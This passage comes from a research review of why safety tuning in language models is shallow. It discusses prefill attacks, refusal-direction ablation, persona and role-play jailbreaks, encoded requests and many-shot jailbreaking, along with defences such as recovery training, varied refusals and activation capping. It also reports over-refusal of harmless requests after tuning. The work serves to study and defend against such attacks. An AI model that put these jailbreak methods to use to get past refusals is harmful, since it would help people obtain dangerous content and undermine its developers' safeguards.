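When the base Qwen 2.5 1.5B was given an agreeable opening to continue, 64% of its answers contained harmful content. Kwon then blocked the early part of the answer from attending to that opening, and the rate fell to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens left it at 64%. The 7B base model behaved similarly, falling from 68% to 30%. In the tuned 1.5B model, the same block on attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 51% to 18% and raised refusals from 3% to 24%. So the opening influences the base and tuned models in much the same way,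 and tuning mainly affects what happens when that influence is blocked.

Tuning is therefore only partly responsible for the weakness to prefill attacks. The base model would have continued the harmful answer anyway, and tuning added a protection that covers little more than the opening of the answer.

"The first few tokens" is also only a rough description of where an answer can go wrong. When Kwon added the harm direction back at just the position where the answer starts, refusals returned for 9% of requests, compared with 42% when he added it throughout the first half of the answer and 6% for the second half. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage inside a refusal that had begun normally. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B then produced harmful answers more than 75% of the time. (Like a prefill attack, this requires control over the model's output.)

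### Refusal tied to the start of a turn

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested newer models with longer harmful starts. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, starting the response with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% in several chat models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

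They also restored the refusals by pausing the model partway through its answer, inserting the template markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and letting it write up to 20 more tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after a 500-token harmful start. This is good evidence for the link hypothesis, because the model could evidently still recognise the harm and refuse, but needed a cue that it was at the start of a turn. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that models refuse much less often without the template markers at the end of the prompt.

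Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, have more than one such transition. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned models, a refusal signal stays strong through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply at the fixed template tokens that end the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that activations at the start of the reasoning strongly predict whether the model will refuse, and that later reasoning often has little influence. Both findings could be true if something present from the start determines how far the signal drops at the end.

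*First Token Matters* (2026) reports that at the start of the reasoning, the late layers favour words such as "Okay" over "Sorry" whether the model eventually refuses or complies, which makes the first word less informative about the outcome. This habit presumably comes from training the model to reason, so post-training stages other than safety tuning can also weaken an immediate refusal.

### From a repeated opening to a single direction

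Repetitive openings could also explain why one direction controls so much of refusal. Labunets makes this case in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starting from the loss on the first token of a refusal. Let h be the model's last-layer activation just before it answers, and let $w_k$ be the output vector for token k, so that a larger overlap between h and $w_k$ makes token k more likely. If the correct first token is r, the gradient of the loss −log p(r) with respect to h is

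$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Gradient descent moves the activation $h$ towards $w_r$, the output vector of the refusal's first token, and away from the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with the same token, training pulls the activations for all harmful requests towards the same vector.

Suppose a model has only three possible first tokens, "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", with output vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Before refusal training, it gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for every harmful request. Training it to start its response with "I" moves the activation along (0.9, −0.1, −0.8). If all the training examples start with "I", they all move the activation in this direction, and ablating that single direction removes the whole change.

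Now suppose half the examples start with "Sorry". Those move along (−0.1, 0.9, −0.8), and the average movement is (0.4, 0.4, −0.8). Ablating this average direction from an "I" example leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0). Training had raised "I" relative to "Sure" by 1.7, and 0.5 of that remains after ablation. Varying the openings therefore preserves part of the refusal, but the examples still share a movement away from "Sure" that one ablation can remove.

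Labunets measures how concentrated such movements are with the stable rank. Put one movement in each row of a matrix M. The stable rank is the total squared length of the rows, divided by the largest part of that total lying along any single direction:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

It equals 1 when all the rows lie along one line, and grows as they spread out. For the first tokens themselves, the result is especially simple. Build a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token, and put a 1 in the column of the token that starts the refusal. With N refusals, the total squared length is N. The most concentrated direction is the column of the commonest token, which contains $c_{\max}$ ones. Hence

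$$\text{sr} = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the frequency of the commonest first token. If 80 refusals all start with one token, the stable rank is 1. With four equally common openings it is 80/20 = 4, but if one of the four accounts for 50 refusals, it is only 1.6. Both of Llama 2's usual openings start with "I", so a training set that resembled its answers would have a stable rank of at most about 1.04.

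The activations can vary less than the targets. In the three-token example with two openings, the targets have a stable rank of 2, but the movements have a stable rank of only 1.52 because they all share the push away from "Sure". The gradient also has to pass back through the network to the middle layers, where ablation works best. Labunets measured the gradient's stable rank in OLMo 2 1B Instruct by pairing 80 harmful requests with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings. More openings raised the stable rank in every layer examined, and it was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer.

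### What the OLMo checkpoints show

If training on first tokens created the refusal direction, another step of that training should move activations along it. Labunets took a small training step on each example, recorded how the activations changed, and restored the weights. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards compliance or random English words moved them the opposite way. The movements also had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, close to those of the model's responses to harmful requests.

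This is limited evidence about the direction's origin, because the steps start from the finished model. If moving along an existing direction makes refusals more likely, training towards refusal will use that direction, however it arose. Showing that first-token training created the direction would require tracking how the activations change from the base model onwards.

The released OLMo 2 1B checkpoints show roughly how refusal develops during training. Unlike some other base models, this one hardly refuses, and a working refusal direction first appears after SFT. Ablating that direction removes substantially more refusals after DPO than after SFT, and the effect stays larger after reinforcement learning.

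Concentration of the refusal signal doesn't explain this increase, because the stable ranks largely overlap across the checkpoints from SFT onwards. Labunets's derivation also covers only SFT, so it gives no reason for refusals to depend more on the direction after DPO. The checkpoints differ in more than training method, so DPO may not be the cause.

### A preference that appears with DPO

DPO can also change a model in ways unrelated to how refusals begin. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used prompts in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and Nguyen measured the probabilities the model assigned to "heads" and "tails". A neutral predictor should assign them equal probability. Nguyen rotated the order of the tasks and the side of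 the coin assigned to each, so a general bias toward "heads" would cancel out.

The base model for OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 55%. That probability changed little after SFT, rose to about 70% after DPO, and stayed there after reinforcement learning when the prompt was plain text. The parallel pipeline for OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model, also included DPO, but the probability stayed near the base level throughout.

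A likely reason is that the Instruct preference data compare chat responses, whereas the Think preference data compare a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's. If so, what the DPO examples compare would matter more than the use of DPO itself, though the pipelines also differ in other ways.

This preference appears in the user's turn, where standard tuning doesn't train the model's predictions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning changes only the first few tokens of an answer. However, preferring harmless outcomes isn't the same as refusing, and Nguyen's test doesn't show whether the preference makes a model harder to jailbreak. Even in the base model, the later layers favoured the harmless outcome more strongly than the output did. SFT suppressed this internal preference, and DPO then produced a stronger version.

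### Varying the refusals

If repetitive refusals make a model fragile, more varied refusals should help. Labunets tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. To compare the models fairly, he used each model's first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. More first tokens gave a higher stable rank and made ablation less effective. Across all of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and 37.5 points with 16.

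The result supports the proposed mechanism, but the test was narrow. Labunets used harmless questions and one small model that already had its own safety tuning. The attack was white-box, so it needed access to the model's internals, and it computed its direction from the same prompts it was tested on. Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions at once, the obvious response to a more spread-out signal, and did not test the fine-tuned models on jailbreak prompts. He considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

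Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole refusal so that it gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request, then explains why. They fine-tuned three aligned models on 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary conversations, then removed each model's refusal direction from its weights.

| Model | Original: refusals before ablation | After | Retrained: refusals before ablation | After |
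|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the protection to a refusal signal spread over more dimensions. Labunets's account offers a simpler explanation, since an answer that begins with its topic has a different first token for nearly every topic. But Abu Shairah and colleagues compared the retrained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same requests and short refusals, so some of the benefit could come from the extra refusal training. The judge also only classified answers as safe or unsafe, so a model that lost its refusal but kept the neutral overview could still have passed. Retraining lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and ablation then damaged the retrained models' general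 abilities more than the originals'.

### Training on recovery

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the protection beyond the opening of a response by training the model to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training response began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. Otherwise, it contained only the refusal. They also mixed in harmless requests to preserve the model's usual behaviour. The table shows attack success on Llama 2 7B Chat, using HEx-PHI requests.

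| Attack | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix search (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining reduced the model's general helpfulness only slightly, with its win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Since the base model was the same throughout, these results show that the form of the tuning has a large effect on which attacks work. The success rate of suffix attacks fell by only half, which fits the evidence from Xie and colleagues that such attacks exploit more than the opening. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

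Recovery training protects best against the kind of harmful start it includes. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama 2 7B Chat: ordinary refusal training, Qi and colleagues' method with 50-token harmful starts, and their own version, which places the harmful passage at varying points in a refusal. Their version tries 32 random positions and trains on the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text.

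| Training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Learning to recover at the start of a response partly carried over to passages in the middle. Training at varying positions nearly closed the gap, with little loss of recovery at the start. It also reduced GCG's success rate on 200 HarmBench requests from 34.5% in the original model to 2.5%, even though GCG changes only the prompt.

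Recovery training still often fails when the harmful start is long. Zhang and colleagues tested a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B model on 500-token harmful starts, far longer than those Qi and colleagues had used to train Llama. It refused 47 to 61% of the time across four benchmarks, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary model. That is a large improvement, but the remaining failures suggest that the model had only partly learned to stop whenever an answer becomes harmful.

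### Putting the judgement before the refusal

Another approach, used in *ShallowDefend* (2026), replaces the usual opening of a response with an assessment of the request, followed by a decision about how to respond. The difference between the aligned and unaligned versions of the model spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. This protects more than the first few tokens, but the fading suggests that text after the decision may still have little protection of its own.

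*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares training methods more broadly, starting from three base models. It tests ordinary SFT, SFT with written reasoning before the safety decision, and ORPO, a preference method that raises the odds of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In this comparison, StrongREJECT mixes plain harmful requests with six attack styles, and WildJailbreak contains adversarial requests. The last measure uses XSTest.

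| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | StrongREJECT attack success | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| | WildJailbreak attack success | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | StrongREJECT attack success | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| | WildJailbreak attack success | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
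| | Harmless requests refused | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | StrongREJECT attack success | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| | WildJailbreak attack success | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

So the same base model can end up with very different vulnerabilities. ORPO's advantage comes partly from its training data, which had to include rejected answers as well as preferred ones and used a different set of prompts.

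In Llama and Qwen models trained to reason before deciding whether to refuse, the refusal signal grew gradually through the layers, whereas SFT and ORPO produced a peak in the middle. If this concentration were the main reason jailbreak prompts work, the models trained with reasoning should have resisted them much better than those trained with ordinary SFT. They did on StrongREJECT, but on WildJailbreak Llama improved by 2.5 points and Gemma by 5.6, while Qwen did slightly worse. A jailbreak prompt can still work if it never triggers the refusal signal, even when that signal is harder to remove from inside the model.

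## Role-play prompts and characters learned in pretraining

A user can sometimes get past a refusal by asking the model to play someone who wouldn't refuse, without disguising the harmful request. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that when such prompts succeed, the model's activations still distinguish the harmful request from a matched harmless one at the request itself, but less clearly at the tokens where the answer begins.

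Role-play prompts may work because models learn to play characters in pretraining. Keeping track of who is speaking, what they know and what they want helps a model predict the next word of a novel or a forum argument. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To predict that ending well, a model must represent his motive in some form. The paper uses the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate.

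A chat is also a document with two speakers, and even a base model will act as a crude assistant when it continues a dialogue in which the assistant has been helpful. On this view, tuning refines the assistant character and leaves the other characters learned in pretraining in place. Marks and colleagues offer evidence that the assistant draws on these older characters. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips. That is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and tuning is very unlikely to have taught it. They say that the general idea is not new, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

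If the idea is right, a role-play prompt changes which character the model writes as. Refusing is part of the assistant character, so the model would refuse less often when writing as a villain in a thriller, since such characters seldom refuse to discuss a crime.

### Mapping the characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the assistant among the other characters a model can play. They studied three aligned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and used 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). They paired each prompt with 240 questions whose answers should depend on the character, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model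 was fully in character, played the part but still called itself an AI, or didn't play the part.

They then averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 of these directions explained 70% of the variation among roles.

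The first component had characters like bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. It ordered the roles very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The model's ordinary assistant responses fell almost at the end of this component, next to the consultants, but well inside the range of the roles on the other leading components.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis, using the same kind of subtraction that gives the refusal direction:

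$$a = \text{mean}(\text{default assistant}) - \text{mean}(\text{roles})$$

The second mean includes only roles that the model played fully. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model.

This agreement matters because the subtraction has a confound. Every role response followed an instruction to play someone, while the default responses followed an instruction to behave normally or no instruction at all. The axis could therefore partly reflect whether the model is role-playing, regardless of the character. The first component has less of this problem because Lu and colleagues computed it from the role vectors alone, but it could still partly separate full role-play from partial role-play.

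### Moving along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues took 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually took on the role but still said they were an AI. Steering away from the assistant made them less likely to identify as an AI. Told it was an economist, Qwen said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often claimed nonhuman identities, and Llama split about evenly between human and nonhuman. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

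They then tested 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to comply and then ask a harmful question. These produced harmful responses 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant reduced the harmful responses significantly, and steering away increased them slightly.

Refusals rose slightly, and only in some models. More often the steered model still discussed the topic but gave a harmless answer, for example suggesting a boycott where the unsteered model had suggested sabotage. Steering along the axis therefore seems to have a different effect from steering along the refusal direction, which makes models decline even harmless requests.

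In a further experiment without steering, Lu and colleagues had the models answer an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles, recorded their position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. Models further from the assistant end gave harmful responses more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for only about 15 to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the assistant seems to make harmful answers possible, and whether the model gives them then seems to depend largely on the new character.

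The models also moved away without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. (The "users" were other language models, so real conversations may differ.)

### Does the axis predate tuning?

Gemma 2 27B was the only one of the three models with a public base version. Lu and colleagues ran the tuned Gemma's role-play responses through the base model and repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the tuned model's. Lu and colleagues concluded that the main differences between characters probably come from pretraining.

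The weakness of this test is that the base model wrote none of the text. A response in a ghost's voice differs from one in a consultant's voice, and any good model of English will represent that difference. The high cosines show that tuning left the representation of these voices largely intact, which fits the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe, but not that the base model would produce the same range of characters itself. Anthropic says more broadly in its summary of the work that the axes from the base and tuned versions of "some of these models" looked very similar, but the paper repeats the component analysis only for Gemma.

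Steering the base models gives better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. They then had the base models continue openings such as "My job is to", 400 times for each opening and steering strength. With steering towards the assistant, more of the speakers in the continuations were therapists and consultants, and fewer had a religious purpose. When the opening asked for a self-description, the speakers became friendlier and more helpful.

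The direction therefore already means roughly "helpful professional" in a model that has never been trained as an assistant. The association with being an AI seems to be added later. But the direction came from the tuned models, and the continuations concerned jobs and personality, so they don't show whether the base models' willingness to help with harmful requests also varies along it.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided the problem of borrowed text by having 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write their own. Each checkpoint wrote about a character called Alex, described either as having a trait (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness or humour) or as having its opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction for that trait. Usable directions appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining,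 although evil developed much sooner than humour. Directions from these base checkpoints could still steer the fully tuned model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form.

Tuning weakened the effect of these directions, mostly at the DPO stage. After SFT, only impoliteness was harder to bring out. Evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out after DPO, the stage at which Nguyen's coin-flip preference for harmless outcomes also appeared in a related OLMo model. The results mostly held for Apertus 8B, except that evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the tuned model. The claim that tuned models inherit personality traits from pretraining is therefore well supported in general, but a little less so for evil, the trait that matters most to jailbreaks.

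### A villain from the pretraining data

Research on emergent misalignment found a feature that directly connects pretraining text with persona-based jailbreaks. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour to behave badly in general. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

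Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was a "toxic persona" feature, which in pretraining text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

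They also found a plausible reason why fine-tuning amplifies the feature. Adding it to the original model, with no other change, made the model better at predicting the bad advice. Training on that advice therefore favors strengthening the feature, which also brings out the villain's other habits. Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so refusal training doesn't seem to create the villain.

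The same feature is active on persona-based jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues measured its peak activation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated it more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than a jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. The comparison with other jailbreaks is more informative, because it reduces the likelihood that the feature only detects harmful subject matter. But these are correlations. Wang and colleagues showed that the feature causes misbehaviour after fine-tuning, but that doesn't mean jailbreak prompts need it to succeed. Persona prompts may also contain more offensive language than other jailbreaks, and the feature responds to offensive language too.

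*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from a model fine-tuned to be evil. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated an evil direction, while direct requests that failed left it near its baseline. Since the activations came from the responses, some of this gap may be the difference between writing something harmful and writing a refusal.

### Holding the model near the assistant

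If persona jailbreaks work by moving the model away from the assistant, preventing that movement should stop them. Lu and colleagues tried this with activation capping. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activation h with

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along it, and τ is a threshold. Despite the name, this sets a minimum. With a threshold of 5, an activation whose component is 3 gets 2 units of v added, and one whose component is 7 stays as it is.

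They chose the threshold from the activations recorded while mapping the roles, and it ended up close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. The method therefore probably alters a good many ordinary responses as well, which makes its effect on capabilities important. They tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. With the best settings, harmful responses to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% and the capability scores hardly changed, with some rising slightly. (Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.)

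So many of these jailbreaks worked to begin with that a 60% reduction would still leave more than a quarter of them succeeding. The figure may also be optimistic, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best one's results on the same tests they had used to choose it. They also checked that setting on a few long conversations, where it kept the model from encouraging one user's delusions and another's suicidal thoughts. They capped only Qwen and Llama, and the jailbreaks came from an existing dataset, so nobody had designed them to get around the cap.

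### A different character, or the assistant playing one?

The assistant and the roles it plays can share features, so describing a jailbreak as swapping the assistant for a villain, as this section has so far, may be too simple. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, when it played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story. After they filtered out generic features, the assistant and the roles had 30, 44 and 24 features in common at an early, a middle and a late layer, while the assistant and the stories had only 1, 7 and 4.

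A model playing a role therefore keeps much of the assistant. Adding certain early-layer features even brought the assistant back in the middle of a role-play, and it began to comment on how it would play the part. These characters were harmless, and a jailbreak persona may keep less of the assistant. Still, Danilov and colleagues' results suggest that a role-play prompt gets the assistant to play a character rather than replacing it.

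A base model can continue any character's speech, but instruction tuning teaches a model to treat "you are a janitor" as an order. Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that developers explicitly train some models to play roles. A persona jailbreak may therefore exploit a model's training to follow instructions as well as the characters it learned in pretraining, which would give tuning a more direct part in the vulnerability.

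The characters do seem to come from pretraining. But without a role-play prompt, the same models gave harmful answers to under 5% of the questions, so having learned a villain character is not enough to make a model unsafe. Capping stopped more than half of the successful jailbreaks without removing any character. Role-play prompts can bring out the villain because tuning holds the model only loosely to the assistant character, which I would count as a shortcoming of tuning. This is close to the link hypothesis, because refusal is tied to a character when it should be tied to recognizing harm.

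Capping edits activations while the model runs, so it shows that a model can be held more firmly to its character, but not that tuning can achieve this. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tries to do so with supervised fine-tuning that trains a safety-minded role into the weights. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier and writes the desired character into the pretraining text, so tuning only has to link the assistant to that character.

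Preventing a model from playing any other character would be a mistake, since novelists need help writing villains. The aim is presumably a model that can speak as a criminal without helping anyone commit a crime. Capped Qwen came fairly close in one of Lu and colleagues' conversations. It agreed to play a broker of insider information, but refused the unethical requests or steered the user towards legal alternatives.

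## Prompts with many examples or unusual encodings

Some jailbreaks use general abilities that a model learned in pretraining, such as reading an uncommon language or an encoded message, or picking up a pattern from examples. Safety tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so it may cover only some of the ways a model can understand a request.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt were the first to set out this idea, in *Jailbroken* (2023), which describes two ways safety training fails. With competing objectives, the prompt forces a choice between refusing and something else that training rewards, such as following a harmless-looking instruction or continuing a text naturally. With mismatched generalization, the request takes a form that the model learned to handle in pretraining but that safety training didn't include, so the model follows the request.

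Mismatched generalization is close to the link hypothesis, and a developer could in principle correct it by tuning on more kinds of input. Competing objectives would be harder to correct that way, because the developer wants the model to do each of the things that conflict.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests. For each request, at least one method worked on GPT-4, and the same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. To test the effect of competing objectives, they asked GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. It gave harmful answers to 7 of the 32 requests, compared with 2 when the phrase was a plain greeting.

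*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* uses encoded requests as its main example of mismatched generalization. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 1, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, so GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable.

However, GPT-4 gave those 11 harmful answers when it had to encode its answer as well. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, it gave 3 harmful answers, slightly more than the 1 it gave to plain requests, and refused 28 requests. So GPT-4 could usually recognise an encoded request as harmful and refuse it. It failed to refuse mainly when it couldn't use its usual wording, which fits the evidence that tuning ties refusal to a few stock openings. The numbers are small, and Wei and colleagues could only assume that the tuning data contained no encoded requests, because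 OpenAI doesn't publish that data.

More recent work has kept the two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them by the kinds of language each training stage covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that jailbreak techniques a model resists separately can succeed when combined, and interprets this as mismatched generalization. Ordinary refusal training leaves large gaps of this kind, as Xie and colleagues found with requests rewritten as code.

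### Many examples in one prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model shown a few English words with their French translations will translate the next English word. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to get around refusals. The prompt contains an invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with many harmful requests, followed by the request the attacker wants answered.

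Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that 5 examples in the prompt had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 consistently jailbroke it. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to jailbreak all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

They also measured the probability of a harmful answer directly, which shows progress long before the model actually writes one. With n examples in the prompt, the average negative log-probability followed a power law:

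$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{harmful answer})] = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

*K* is the curve's floor. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes. *C* then sets the intercept, which reflects how strongly the model resists with few examples, and *a* sets the slope, which reflects how quickly the model learns from additional examples.

Suppose K is 0, C is 10 and a is 0.5. The left side falls from 10 with one example to 1 with 100 examples. If tuning doubles C, reaching 1 takes 400 examples. If tuning instead halves a, it takes 10,000. Raising the intercept, which C sets, means the attack needs more examples, but only a slope (a) near zero would stop it at every length.

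Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept of the power law but left its slope roughly unchanged, as did training models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts. In-context learning on harmless tasks also followed power laws, and larger models learned faster. Anil and colleagues suggest that the attack uses the same mechanism as useful in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove without harming the model. The similarity supports the inheritance hypothesis, although different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

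### Can tuning flatten the slope?

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples made up of many-shot prompts that end in a proper response, normal conversations, and a harmless pattern-learning task. They plot the logarithm of the average loss, so a negative slope means that the attack gets stronger with more examples in the prompt. On prompts that teach the model to insult the user, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model was highly vulnerable, but the fine-tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate answer. The fine-tuned model could still learn harmless patterns, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

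The length of the training prompts may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful answers, or 65 of insults, and tested with up to 48, so none of their test attacks were longer than the longest training attacks.

On one of their datasets, the slope after tuning was still −0.011. They project that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they consider out of reach because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit. Their result shows that tuning can change how a model learns from harmful examples, but not that it can do so at every prompt length.

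### The model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason why longer prompts might always win. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. They write this distribution P as a weighted average of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = w\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}$$

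The prior weight w is the bad component's share before the model reads any prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the bad component against the good one:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s)}{P_{\text{good}}(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more likely under the bad component raises these odds, so the model's next sentence comes mostly from that component.

The theorem needs the two components to stay distinguishable. However much text the bad component has already written, its prediction for the next sentence must differ from the good component's by more than some fixed β, averaged over such texts:

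$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_{\text{bad}}}\left[D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{bad}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P_{\text{good}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right] > \beta$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare aligned and base models. The condition means each sentence from the bad component adds, on average, more than β to the log-odds. The bad component must also behave badly after every prompt, meaning that its average score under a function that rates behaviour from −1 to 1 never exceeds some negative number γ.

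Under these conditions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

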